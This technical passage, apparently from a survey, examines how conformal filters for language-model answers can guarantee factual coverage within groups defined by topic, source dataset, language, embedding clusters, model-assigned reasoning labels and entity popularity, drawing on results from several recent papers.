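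A third filter in the comparison, the method of Cherian and colleagues, uses a threshold that varies with measurable features of the prompt and response. At the 80% target, its coverage was 76% on requests for information, 84% on requests for interpretation and 85% on requests for advice. The single threshold had given these intents almost equal coverage. Noh and colleagues attribute the 9-point gap to the difficulty of capturing intent with a linear function of simple features.

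The gap is consistent with the theory. A guarantee for a class of functions does not extend to groups outside the class, and a threshold that varies with one set of features can shift failures from one topic to another. A topic label that looks unnecessary under a single threshold can therefore become necessary once the team adds other variables. Measuring coverage by topic again after every addition is a sensible precaution, even if the topics showed no gap at the start.

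### How fine the taxonomy can be

Narrower topics can reveal differences that broad ones hide, but they leave fewer calibration questions per topic. Splitting the 1,500 calibration questions across ExpertQA's 32 fields would leave an average of 47 per field. With a 90% target, the true coverage from a calibration set of that size has a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with about 1.3 points for three equal domains of 500 questions each. These figures assume independent questions and no ties. With 32 fields, coverage in some of them will be several points below the target by chance.

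Noh and colleagues saw this when they split their data into 24 groups by the risk index. Average coverage stayed close to the target, but coverage in individual groups varied widely over 100 runs. They then merged the groups into eight clusters with similar distributions of conformity scores, and gave each cluster one threshold. Coverage became steadier, though it no longer converged exactly on the target in each group. A group's coverage can fall short of the target by at most the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of acceptable outputs in the group and the share in its cluster.

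The same idea works for topics. A team can merge topics that have similar scores even if their subjects differ, so cardiology might share a threshold with tax law. The team should do this on the discovery set because merging uses judged answers. Merged groups lose some of the advantage of having names, although the operator can still publish the list of topics in each.

An operator who calibrates each topic separately can collect extra judged questions on a rare topic, provided that they resemble the questions users ask on it, because Xu and Yu's theorem assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable within a group. This is harder when groups overlap. For example, collecting extra Welsh questions also raises the share of Welsh among the medical questions, so the medical guarantee would apply to a mix of languages that the service doesn't receive. The operator can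 correct for this by weighting the calibration questions or by listing Welsh medical questions as a group.

### The dataset a question came from

Research papers often group questions by source dataset because the label comes with the data and is unambiguous. Cherian and colleagues suggest grouping medical questions by "data provenance" as an alternative to medical area. Their pool contains 3,047 questions from HealthSearchQA, 1,077 from K-QA, 627 from MedicationQA and 100 from LiveQA. HealthSearchQA supplies almost two thirds of the pool, so a marginal guarantee calibrated on the pool mostly reflects performance on HealthSearchQA. LiveQA supplies 2%, so a marginal guarantee with a 90% target could hold even if every LiveQA answer failed.

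*Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) calibrated a separate threshold for each source. Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents related to a question and giving them to the model that writes the answer. The paper's method, Conformal-RAG, also uses the documents to score each claim. For each document, it multiplies the document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and the highest product is the claim's score. GPT-4o wrote the answers, split them into claims and judged the calibration claims against reference answers.

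The paper offers group guarantees "without requiring manual labelling", which refers to judging the calibration claims, not to assigning the groups, which the datasets already supplied. One experiment used the five parts of the same medical collection as its groups, and the other used two sets of Wikipedia questions, PopQA and HotpotQA. Feng and colleagues state that the group labels were available when a new question arrived. That was true in the experiments, but a user's question would not come with a group label.

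They are only partly right to describe the five medical parts as organised by topic, because two of the parts are the halves of K-QA, which differ in whether a physician or a language model wrote the reference answer. PopQA and HotpotQA differ in kind as well as subject, since HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. An operator could make this difference a permissible variable by estimating from a question's wording how many facts it needs.

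Feng and colleagues tested targets from 60% to 95%. Their plot, which gives no figures, shows coverage close to the target in all five medical groups. When they used confidences from the language model alone, coverage on LiveQA fell slightly below the target when the target was under 80%. They credit retrieval with making coverage steadier across groups, but LiveQA has so few questions that chance could explain the shortfall equally well. If 50 questions were used to set the threshold and 50 to test it, measured coverage at an 80% target would have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

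These tests used a separate threshold for each medical source, so the results support separate calibration but do not show that it was necessary. Cherian and colleagues report retention by medical source, but they report coverage only for biographies grouped by page views. Neither experiment measured how much coverage would differ across the medical sources under a single threshold.

A change of source can still reduce coverage substantially. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that returns one set of passages supporting a claim and another refuting it, each with its own coverage guarantee. On VitaminC, a fact-checking benchmark, coverage stayed within 3.0 points of the target for support and 5.4 points for refutation. On questions of the same type from another benchmark, FEVER, it fell short by up to 12.7 points because the new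 cases were not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Recalibrating by group removed much of the shortfall for supporting passages. Filtered answers would lose coverage for the same reason, but the size of the drop may not carry over, since the units in this experiment are claims rather than prompts.

In a deployed service, the closest counterpart to the dataset of origin is the channel through which a question arrives, such as a patient portal, a telephone transcript or a partner's website. The operator defines the channels, the system records them automatically, and nobody has to interpret the text to assign one. Questions from different channels can differ in spelling, length and the expertise of the people asking. But a new channel starts with no judged answers. Under separate calibration, its threshold is therefore infinite and the filter deletes everything, so the operator must either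 judge some answers before launch or use a threshold calibrated on other data, without a guarantee for the new channel.

### Whether a topic gap is a popularity gap

Topics differ in how obscure their subjects are and how hard their questions are, so a coverage gap between two topics may be due entirely to these differences. In the following invented example, coverage under a single threshold depends only on whether the subject is well known.

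| Topic | Coverage, well-known subjects | Coverage, obscure subjects | Share of obscure subjects | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 95% | 75% | 10% | 93% |
| History | 95% | 75% | 40% | 87% |

Separate thresholds would close the 6-point coverage gap between medicine and history. But lowering the medicine threshold to bring coverage down from 93% to 90% might also reduce coverage of obscure medical questions, already the worst covered in medicine, from 75% to 67.5%. Raising the history threshold might bring coverage there to 79.5% on obscure subjects and 97% on well-known ones. Both topics would then have exactly 90% coverage overall. Conditioning on popularity instead would fix the low coverage of obscure questions in both topics.

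To tell whether a coverage gap between topics only reflects differences in popularity or difficulty, a team has to compare topics among prompts that are similar in these respects. If the gap disappears, the topic label was only a stand-in for them. If it persists, the topic adds information, perhaps because the field has changed since the model was trained and the model confidently repeats old facts. This comparison needs enough judged prompts for every topic at each level of popularity or difficulty, which is probably why experiments tend to report one grouping at a time.

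Popularity and textual risk can matter even when the topic is fixed. In the experiment of Noh and colleagues, all the biographies belong to one topic in the ordinary sense, but coverage at the 80% target still varied by 11 points with page views. The medical answers all belong to one domain, and coverage varied just as much with the risk index. But Noh and colleagues did not cross any of their groupings, so the experiment can't show whether a topic gap remains when popularity or risk is fixed. The experiments of Feng and colleagues and of Cherian and colleagues don't test this either. The gap that Rubashevskii and colleagues found between landmarks and inventions could also be a difference in popularity, if the landmarks in their data were more obscure than the inventions.

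Crossing the groupings could also show gaps that average out overall. For example, intent made no difference to overall medical coverage, but requests for advice might fail more often than requests for information among high-risk answers and less often among low-risk ones.

Until a team has made this comparison on its own prompts, it can reasonably include a few broad topics that matter to the people who rely on the guarantee, and look to other variables for the causes of failure. For example, a hospital may want a guarantee for medical questions whether or not they are harder than others. That need is a good reason to include the topic, but it doesn't make the topic a good predictor of which answers fail.

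### What a language label mixes together

Language seems an obvious candidate because models are usually trained on far more English than Welsh. Noh et al., Feng et al. and Cherian et al. do not report coverage by prompt language, so we can't tell from their results whether language is a useful variable.

Lower accuracy in a language is a reason to measure coverage there but, as with topics, coverage may not be lower too. Coverage also depends on whether the confidences are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the claims with a confidence of 0.8 are true. Under a threshold shared across languages, a model that is overconfident in Welsh will tend to have low coverage there, while an underconfident one will tend to have high coverage but lose true claims. Even perfectly calibrated confidences do not guarantee equal coverage if answers are longer in one language than in another.

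The confidence score alone can introduce a language gap. Conformal-RAG's score multiplies two similarities to a retrieved document. If the documents are in English and the question and answer are in Spanish, both similarities may be lower than if all the text were in one language. A drop of 10% in each lowers the product by 19%. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the threshold is 0.257. With that drop, a true claim that would score 0.30 in English would score 0.243 in Spanish, and the filter would delete it. False claims would also score lower, so coverage in Spanish could exceed the target while users received very little text. A separate threshold for Spanish would then restore true claims.

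Tokenisation can have a similar effect. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and a tokeniser built mainly on English often cuts words in other languages into more pieces. If confidence is calculated by multiplying token probabilities, the extra tokens lower it whether or not the claim is true. With a probability of 0.95 per token, a claim of ten tokens gets a confidence of 0.60, and the same claim cut into twenty tokens gets 0.36.

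Questions in different languages also differ in subject matter. People who write in Welsh may ask more often about schools, councils and benefits in Wales, on which a model has probably seen little text in any language. Translated benchmarks remove this difference by using the same questions in every language, but their Welsh questions are translated from English and may be about American presidents and baseball. These questions are not exchangeable with what Welsh speakers ask, so thresholds calibrated on them carry no guarantee for those speakers. Mistakes in the translated reference answers can also make true claims look false.

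A team can separate some of these causes by translating in the other direction. For example, coverage might be 92% on ordinary English questions and 80% on questions that users wrote in Welsh, rising to 84% when the team translates the Welsh questions into English and runs the model again. If the translations are good and the samples large, roughly 8 points of the 12-point gap come from what the Welsh speakers ask about and 4 from the language itself. A variable for local subject matter would then catch more of the failures than a language label. It would also protect people who ask about Welsh schools in English, whom a language label misses.

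The operator can set a separate threshold for Welsh without knowing what causes the gap. Exchangeable Welsh prompts with reliable judgements are enough for the guarantee, but a judge that makes more mistakes in Welsh would undermine both the calibration and any measurement of the gap.

### Which language a prompt is in

A service can take the language from a user's settings or run a language detector on the text. Settings are stable and require no computation, but a person with an English interface may write in Polish. A detector uses the actual prompt, but it can confuse closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Danish, and a three-word prompt gives it little evidence. The detector's developers decide which languages count as distinct and whether Hindi written in Latin letters counts as Hindi. As with a topic classifier, the guarantee applies to the detector's label, so "90% coverage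 in Danish" refers to prompts the detector labels Danish, which may differ slightly from those a Danish reader would call Danish.

Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A detector that returns one label usually returns the language with the most text, so a prompt that is half Spanish and half English can change groups when the user adds a word. If a user pastes in a long French contract and asks a one-line question about it in English, the detector will usually label the prompt French, although the user expects an answer in English.

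One way to handle code-switched prompts is to assign each one to the group of every language that makes up at least, say, a fifth of its words, and to fit the threshold with overlapping groups. As with mixed topics, the guarantees for Spanish and English would not cover the code-switched prompts as a group. If a service receives many of these prompts, it is better to give them their own group and collect judged examples. Translated benchmarks are a poor source of such examples because each question is normally in one language.

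The language of the response is a separate permissible variable, and it may be closer to the cause of failure if the confidence score depends on how the claims are worded. If a user asks for an explanation of a French contract in English, the response label would be English. The operator should decide which of the two languages the guarantee refers to, since a user could reasonably read "90% coverage for French" either way.

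## Embedding clusters and labels assigned by a model

People name groups such as topics and languages in advance, but software can also form groups from the prompts. A clustering algorithm can sort prompts by the similarity of their text, or a language model can answer fixed questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous. Neither method needs human annotators, and both give permissible variables if the operator treats calibration prompts and new prompts alike. But neither uses information about which answers failed, so coverage may be the same in all the resulting groups.

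### Fitting clusters and keeping them fixed

Clustering starts with an encoder, a model trained to convert texts with similar meanings into similar embeddings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the prompts' embeddings into k clusters. It begins with k provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its assigned embeddings. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

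To use the clusters for group thresholds, a team runs k-means on prompts that it won't use for calibration and saves the final centres, μ₁ to μₖ. From then on the centres stay fixed. A prompt x with embedding e(x) belongs to

cluster(x) = the j for which ‖e(x) − μⱼ‖ is smallest.

The team sorts the calibration prompts by this rule, computes a threshold for each cluster, and sorts every new prompt by the same rule.

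K-means needs no judged answers, so the team can fit it to a log of ordinary traffic and save the judged prompts for calibration. If the provider withdraws the encoder, the team can fit new clusters with another encoder, assign the calibration prompts to them and recompute the thresholds without judging any more answers.

Every prompt has a nearest centre, even one that resembles nothing in the log. The first question about a newly approved drug might be grouped with questions about vitamins and get their threshold. One precaution is to put all prompts farther than a fixed distance from every centre in a separate group, although that group will have few calibration prompts and probably a strict threshold.

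### Encoder, number of clusters, seed and membership

The guarantee holds for any settings chosen without the calibration labels, but the settings determine which groups it applies to.

The encoder determines which prompts count as similar. A multilingual encoder may place a Welsh question next to its English translation, while one trained mainly on English may put all the Welsh questions together, whatever they ask. Encoders also have a maximum input length. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) sets it to 512 tokens. That is enough for most exam questions, but if a user pastes a long email thread and asks about it at the end, the embedding won't reflect the question.

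The number of clusters involves the same trade-off as the number of topics. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 90% target, ten equal clusters would have 100 prompts each, and true coverage in a cluster would have a standard deviation of about 3 points from one calibration set to another. With 50 clusters of 20 prompts, it would be about 6 points. K-means clusters are rarely equal in size, so some of the 50 would probably have fewer than nine calibration prompts, and the filter would delete every answer in those clusters. Fedorova and colleagues chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances a close fit to the embeddings against the number of clusters, and got between 27 and 42 clusters for their four benchmarks. The criterion is calculated from the texts alone, so it doesn't favour a number that separates well-covered prompts from badly covered ones.

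K-means also depends on its random starting centres. Heart drugs and blood-pressure drugs might share a cluster with one seed and be separated with another. The team can fix any seed in advance, but trying twenty and keeping the one with the best calibration results would void the guarantee. Different seeds are more useful as a check on the discovery set. A 10-point coverage gap that appears with one seed and vanishes with the next nine is probably due to chance or an arbitrary boundary. A gap that recurs with most seeds and involves largely the same prompts is better evidence of a real coverage problem. The experiments below compare encoders but not seeds, so a team would have to run this check itself.

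k-means assigns each prompt to exactly one cluster, so a small change of wording can move a prompt near a boundary into another cluster with a very different threshold. A Gaussian mixture model avoids this by giving each prompt a probability of belonging to each cluster. The method of Gibbs and colleagues accepts these probabilities as functions in F. If the fitted contributions of two clusters are 0.5 and 0.8, a prompt with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets a threshold of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. The guarantee for each cluster then applies to a population in which each prompt is weighted by its probability of belonging to that cluster.

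Fedorova and colleagues fitted a mixture model but converted its probabilities into yes-or-no memberships. A question belongs to a cluster if its probability for that cluster is at least the cluster's average in the fitting sample. With 39 clusters, that average is typically 2.6%, so a question can easily belong to several. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, 38% of questions did. Setting thresholds for these clusters requires a method that allows overlapping groups.

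### Clusters that follow wording instead of failure

K-means groups texts by the distances between their embeddings and does not use conformity scores. The clusters therefore tend to reflect the largest differences between the texts, which may be differences in format.

Suppose half the users of a pharmacy assistant type short questions, and the other half paste a form that begins with the patient's age and weight. With k = 2, the algorithm may well separate the forms from the free text. Suppose also that a fifth of the questions in each half concern doses that changed last year, and that coverage is 70% on these and 95% on the rest. Coverage in both clusters is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%, so setting a separate threshold for each cluster would leave coverage on questions about the changed doses at 70%.

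Clusters based on meaning can also hide coverage failures. One of the MMLU clusters that Fedorova and colleagues fitted contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions in their evaluation set and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions, so it grouped questions by subject but mixed two levels of difficulty. Closely related subjects can differ in coverage, too. When Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold for 16 MMLU subjects, coverage was too high on "professional medicine" and too low on "clinical knowledge". If a single medical cluster had contained both, these errors might have cancelled out in its average coverage.

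To find out what a cluster has captured, a team can read the prompts nearest its centre and list the words that are much more common inside it than outside. It can also have a model paraphrase a few hundred prompts and count how many move to a different cluster. If a third of them move, the clusters depend heavily on wording. Even a cluster with a clear meaning is worth conditioning on only if its coverage gap is larger than random partitions of the same sizes would produce.

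### Clusters and assigned labels in multicalibration

Much of the evidence on groups of this kind comes from work on calibrated confidences. *Multicalibration* requires confidences to be calibrated within every listed group as well as overall. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They had to create the groups first, because prompts don't come with the attributes, such as age or sex, that earlier work had used.

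The groups came from either embedding clusters or labels assigned by a model. To form the clusters, the texts were embedded, the embeddings were reduced to 20 dimensions, and a Gaussian mixture was fitted to them together with the answering model's confidence in its answer. Two questions on the same subject could therefore fall into different clusters if that model was sure of one answer and unsure of the other. Other encoders and dimension-reduction methods led to similar conclusions.

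The proposed labels were a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge or is ambiguous. The resulting groups can overlap, and people can understand them. In the experiments, however, the model chose from a list of 23 categories, including "geometry", "common misconceptions" and "hypothetical scenarios". Another model, StableBeluga2, had drawn up the list after seeing questions from the datasets. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well yes-or-no questions work.

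The tests covered six question-answering datasets, including MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and four models that are now old and small, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On MMLU, the best method that used clusters lowered the score from 0.305 for the raw confidences to 0.224. A simple correction that used no groups lowered it to 0.228, so the clusters accounted for only about a twentieth of the improvement on MMLU, and they added nothing on MathQA.

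The assigned categories also helped a little. Detommaso and colleagues measured calibration error within sixteen true MMLU topics, which the model's labels only approximated. On all sixteen topics, their preferred multicalibration method had a lower error than the comparable correction without groups, though mostly by small margins. For law, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was roughly 36 points before correction, 10 after the ungrouped correction and 9 after the grouped one.

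This is a calibration result about the probabilities assigned to single answers, with no conformal threshold or measurement of coverage. A grouping can improve calibration without affecting coverage. Suppose that half of the claims with a confidence of 0.3 in one cluster are true. Multicalibration would raise their confidence to about 0.5, but a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would delete them either way. A grouping matters for coverage if false claims above the threshold are more common in some groups than in others. Groups in which the model is overconfident, particularly at high confidence levels, are therefore good candidates to test.

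### Yes-or-no questions about the reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues also asked a model yes-or-no questions, but about the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks, and a larger model, Gemma4-31B, then answered ten questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty about a fact needed for the answer, treats at least two answers as plausible, or checks a key step in another way. Gemma received only the reasoning, without the original question, the reference answer or the confidence. The resulting groups overlap because the same reasoning can express uncertainty and include a check.

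These groups exposed errors that cancelled out inside embedding clusters. In a cluster of computer-security questions, 87 answers had confidences between 70% and 80% after multicalibration on the clusters. Their overall accuracy of 75% matched those confidences, but accuracy was only 50% on the 34 where the model's reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, and 91% on the other 53. The subgroups are small and the paper picked this case as an illustration, so a typical gap is probably smaller.

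Across all the questions, the improvement was more modest but consistent. The table shows Brier scores on held-out questions, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | No groups | Embedding clusters | Reasoning questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

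On three of the four benchmarks, the clusters added almost nothing once the reasoning questions were included. PopQA is the exception, possibly because its questions follow a small number of templates, such as asking for a person's occupation or a film's director, and the clusters probably correspond closely to these templates. If a small model correctly answers many questions about occupations but few about directors, grouping questions by wording will also predict its failures.

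The clusters transferred badly to other benchmarks. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted their method on MMLU and applied it to TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.259 with no groups, 0.272 with clusters and 0.184 with the reasoning questions. Each trivia question was matched to the nearest exam-subject cluster, but that cluster's correction was often wrong for it. A reasoning question such as "Does the reasoning express uncertainty?" means much the same on both benchmarks. The reasoning questions transferred better without the clusters than with them in 11 of 12 benchmark pairings.

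The choice of labelling model also mattered. On MMLU, the reasoning questions alone gave a Brier score of 0.113 when Gemma4-31B answered them, 0.123 with Qwen3-8B and 0.127 with Qwen3-4B, no better than the clusters. Some of Gemma's advantage might come from its ability to answer the exam questions correctly and detect faulty reasoning, which would help less on unfamiliar questions. Grouping by the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think" takes much less computation and did surprisingly well, with a score of 0.118. The cut-offs for these groups came from correctness labels on a separate sample, as a conformal guarantee would also require.

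The questions need to suit the criterion. When the task was to detect unsafe responses rather than wrong answers, adding the ten original questions to the clusters reduced the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Also adding five questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm, reduced it to 0.102.

Like Detommaso and colleagues' paper, this one measured calibration rather than coverage. To use its groups for a conformal guarantee, a team could put ten indicators and a constant in F. It wouldn't need separate indicators for the "no" answers, because exact coverage over all prompts and over the "yes" group implies exact coverage over the rest. But coverage could be well above the target in rare groups. Only 402 of the 14,609 pieces of reasoning, or 2.8%, contained an unresolved contradiction. With 5,000 calibration prompts, coverage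 in that group could exceed the target by as much as 11/(5,001 × 0.028), or about 8 points, so the filter might delete far more from answers in that group than a 90% target requires.

Some providers hide the reasoning or show only a summary. As with any variable computed from the response, the guarantee also does not apply to a fixed set of prompts. The questions concern a single final answer, and in a biography with thirty claims, doubt about one date may be weak evidence about the other twenty-nine.

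### Embeddings as continuous features

A threshold can also depend directly on the embedding, without clusters. Rubashevskii and colleagues reduced each prompt's embedding from 768 numbers to 32, then used their small network to predict from it how strict the filter should be. Their formal guarantee is only marginal, so the evidence for using the embedding comes from measured coverage.

The method, calibrated jointly on inventions and landmarks, brought coverage in both categories closer to the target than a single threshold did. A larger test used all eight categories of text and two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma-3 12B. The network never received the category labels. The table shows average coverage for a target of 80%.

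| Category | Mistral, one threshold | Mistral, embedding-based | Gemma, one threshold | Gemma, embedding-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| Biographies | 81% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Artworks | 75% | 81% | 65% | 81% |
| Books | 84% | 81% | 86% | 81% |
| Cities | 79% | 80% | 86% | 81% |
| Films | 84% | 79% | 88% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 73% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| Events | 78% | 82% | 74% | 78% |

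For Mistral, using the embedding reduced the average distance from the target from 3.6 points to 0.9, while separate thresholds based on the true categories reduced it to 0.3. The embedding therefore provided most of the improvement that the true categories did. Answers kept an average of 3.7 claims with or without the embedding, but the filter became stricter on landmarks and more lenient on inventions.

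A grouping that is useful for one model may be less useful for another. In the single-threshold columns, landmarks had the lowest coverage with Mistral but were on target with Gemma, and biographies were undercovered only with Gemma. A team that replaces its language model should therefore test its groups again, even if the prompts and the encoder haven't changed.

The choice of encoder made little difference. With four encoders, the average distance from the target ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 points, against 3.6 for the single threshold. Reducing the embeddings to between 4 and 32 dimensions kept the distance to 1.5 points or less. But texts about cities and texts about films are easy to tell apart, so most encoders should separate them. The experiment doesn't show whether the embedding also separates good from bad coverage within a category, for example by distinguishing famous landmarks from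 obscure ones.

These averages are taken over many random splits, but an operator who calibrates only once gets a single split, and coverage varies more between splits with the embedding-based threshold. With Mistral, the standard deviation of a category's coverage across splits averaged 5.7 points with that threshold and 3.7 points with the single threshold. Much of this variation is noise from measuring coverage on about 90 test texts per category, but the increase comes from the learned thresholds. For landmarks, the extra variation is reasonable to accept because the method corrects a 7-point shortfall. Coverage on cities was already within a point of the target, so the method added variation there with almost no correction.

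The measurements also depend on GPT-4o, which judged the claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared its judgements with people's on 40 claims and found good agreement. But that is only about five claims for each of the eight categories, too few to show whether GPT-4o is stricter on some categories than on others. If it is, some of the coverage gaps come from its judgements.

### Clusters built from conformity scores

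A team can also cluster groups of prompts by their conformity scores. It starts with many small groups, makes a histogram of the scores in each, and runs k-means on the histograms. This puts groups whose answers need similar thresholds in the same cluster, whatever their prompts are about.

Merging groups into one cluster can leave some of them off target, however much calibration data the team collects. Suppose a cluster contains two equally common groups, and the threshold that gives 90% coverage across the cluster gives 92% in one group and 88% in the other. As the calibration set grows, the cluster's coverage approaches 90%, but the gap between the groups remains. The error disappears only if the merged groups have the same coverage at the chosen threshold.

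Clusters based on conformity scores use label information, because a score exists only after somebody has judged the answer. An operator therefore can't use the score to assign a new prompt to a cluster. The operator first has to assign the prompt to a small group using something known before the answer is judged, such as the prompt's embedding or the length of the response, and then look up that group's cluster in a saved list. Embedding clusters could serve as the small groups.

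The histograms should come from the discovery set, because forming the clusters from the calibration scores would leak labels, even though every small group was permissible.

Setting aside separate data to form clusters can be worthwhile. Suppose a team has 1,500 judged answers in 24 equal groups and an 80% target. Calibrating each group separately uses about 62 answers per group, and each group's true coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the team uses 500 answers to form eight equal clusters, each cluster has 125 answers left for calibration, and the standard deviation falls to about 3.5 points. But each group's histogram is based on only about 21 answers. At a threshold that truly covers 80% of a group, the measured share has a standard error of about 9 points, so the clustering algorithm could easily merge groups that need different thresholds. Starting with fewer, larger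 groups would make the histograms more reliable but would hide any differences within those groups.

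## Entity popularity

Entity popularity is how much attention the person, place or work in a prompt receives. Unlike clusters and model-assigned labels, which depend only on the text of a prompt or response, it adds outside information. Models tend to answer more accurately about subjects that appear often in their training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so researchers use stand-ins for frequency, such as views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

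### Why rarity may predict errors that the confidence misses

Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, but as with topics, this lowers coverage only if enough of the false claims have confidences above the threshold.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions such as who directed a film or where a basketball player was born. It measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer. Wrong answers still had an average confidence of 0.765. On films and songs, models were generally more confident in wrong answers that often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. After the analysis controlled for how often the two appeared together and for the answer's popularity, the subject's popularity correlated only weakly with confidence (−0.01 to 0.17).

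If wrong answers about obscure and famous subjects have similar confidences, a single threshold removes about the same share of wrong answers in each group. Obscure subjects have more errors to begin with, so more remain after filtering and coverage is lower.

On the basketball questions, GPT-3.5's wrong answers were mostly well-known cities. These cities had a median of 186 sitelinks, roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the city, against 75 for the true birthplaces. GPT-3.5 named only about 13 different cities for every 100 mistakes. This suggests that confident errors come from falling back on well-known cities. If a model gives the same city each time it answers a given question, a confidence score based on repetition will be high even when the city is wrong. For films, however, the directors GPT-3.5 wrongly named were typically less well known than the real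 ones.

Some confidence scores already reflect rarity. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) tested 1,513 facts about celebrities and their parents in both directions. One question names the celebrity and asks for a parent, while the other names the parent, who is usually obscure, and asks for a child. The table gives results for GPT-Instruct, an older OpenAI model, as shares of all questions.

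| Question | Wrong | Wrong, with high token probability | Wrong, with stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the celebrity's mother or father? | 45% | 28% | 22% |
| Name a child of the parent | 85% | 6% | 26% |

If a filter deleted every answer with a low token probability, coverage would be 94% on questions about obscure parents and 72% on questions about celebrities. If the filter used stated certainty instead, coverage would be 74% and 78%, respectively. Popularity would be worth conditioning on in both cases, but obscure subjects would need a stricter threshold only with stated certainty.

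*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers another reason why coverage might be poor on famous subjects. It separates hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from those that do not. From the least popular of three groups of subjects to the most popular, hallucinations without real associations fell from 94% of answers to 34%, while those based on real associations rose from 1% to 14%. A confidence score that mainly reflects whether the model has recalled something about the subject will flag the first type but fail to flag the second. A team therefore has to measure whether coverage rises or falls with popularity under its own confidence score.

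Rarity can also keep the correct answer out of the model's samples, in which case no threshold can put it in the answer set. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that the model gave a probability of at least 0.95, and ranked the correct answer among the model's alternatives. Its median rank was 5 or 6 on TriviaQA, which mostly covers well-known subjects. On PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, it was 16 for a Qwen model and 42 for Mistral 7B. An answer ranked that low will seldom appear among 20 samples. The two benchmarks also word their questions differently, so popularity may not explain the whole difference.

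### Measuring popularity

Cherian and colleagues used page views from a single month. That is enough to separate presidents from village councillors, but a death or a new film can multiply a person's views for a few weeks. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) averages monthly views over three years and divides subjects into three groups, with cutoffs at 1,000 and 100,000 views.

Another source is Wikidata, an open database that stores facts as statements, each with a property (such as date of birth) and a value. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, grouped people into four bands by their number of properties, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 100. *Beyond Questions* (2026) counts statements instead. In its random sample, 62% of entities had fewer than 20 statements and 5% had 50 or more. A random sample underrepresents the famous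 subjects people tend to ask about, so an operator should set the bands from a log of its own traffic.

Page views reflect what readers look up, whereas Wikidata counts reflect what editors and automatic imports have recorded. An import from a sports database can give a little-known footballer dozens of properties. Some subjects need a different count. For questions about who wrote an academic paper, *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) uses the number of times that paper has been cited.

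View counts are highly skewed, which matters if the threshold varies smoothly with them. Cherian and colleagues capped the counts at their 95th percentile, because the largest ones caused numerical problems, and made the threshold a cubic function of the capped counts. If the cap were 100,000, subjects with 50 and 500 views would differ by less than half a percent of the range, and a cubic would usually give them almost the same threshold. On a logarithmic scale, they would be a fifth of the range apart. Adding one to each count before taking the logarithm handles pages with no views. Grouping the counts into bands avoids having to choose a scale, but the threshold then jumps at each boundary.

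### Linking a prompt to an entity

To look up a count, the operator needs to know which entity the prompt is about. Entity-linking software finds names in the text and matches each one to a database entry.

Many prompts, such as "How long should I boil an egg?", name no entity. They should have their own group, because recording their popularity as zero would put them with prompts about the most obscure people and give them an unrelated threshold. Prompts containing a name that the software can't match should be another group if there are enough of them, since the name may belong to somebody too obscure for the database.

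When a prompt names several entities, the operator must choose one count or combine them. The lowest count suits "Did Marie Curie ever meet this laboratory assistant?", because the model needs to know about both people. It works badly for "Write a biography of Ada Lovelace for a school in Llanelli", where the town is incidental. The operator can use the discovery set to compare the lowest count, the average and the main subject's count, and then apply one rule in both calibration and deployment.

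Linking errors are likely to affect obscure people most, because software may match their names to famous namesakes. Suppose the software links 1,000 prompts to well-known people, but 50 of the prompts are about other people with the same names. Coverage could be only 60% on those 50 and about 92% on the rest, and the group as a whole would still meet a 90% target. A description in the prompt, such as "the Leeds architect", can help the software identify the right person.

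Neither of the main biography experiments tests whether software can find a name in a user's own words, because both put the names into a fixed request for a biography. Cherian and colleagues took names from Wikipedia, and Liu and Wu kept only people they could match to a Wikidata entry, so both experiments leave out people with no entry, about whom a model probably knows least.

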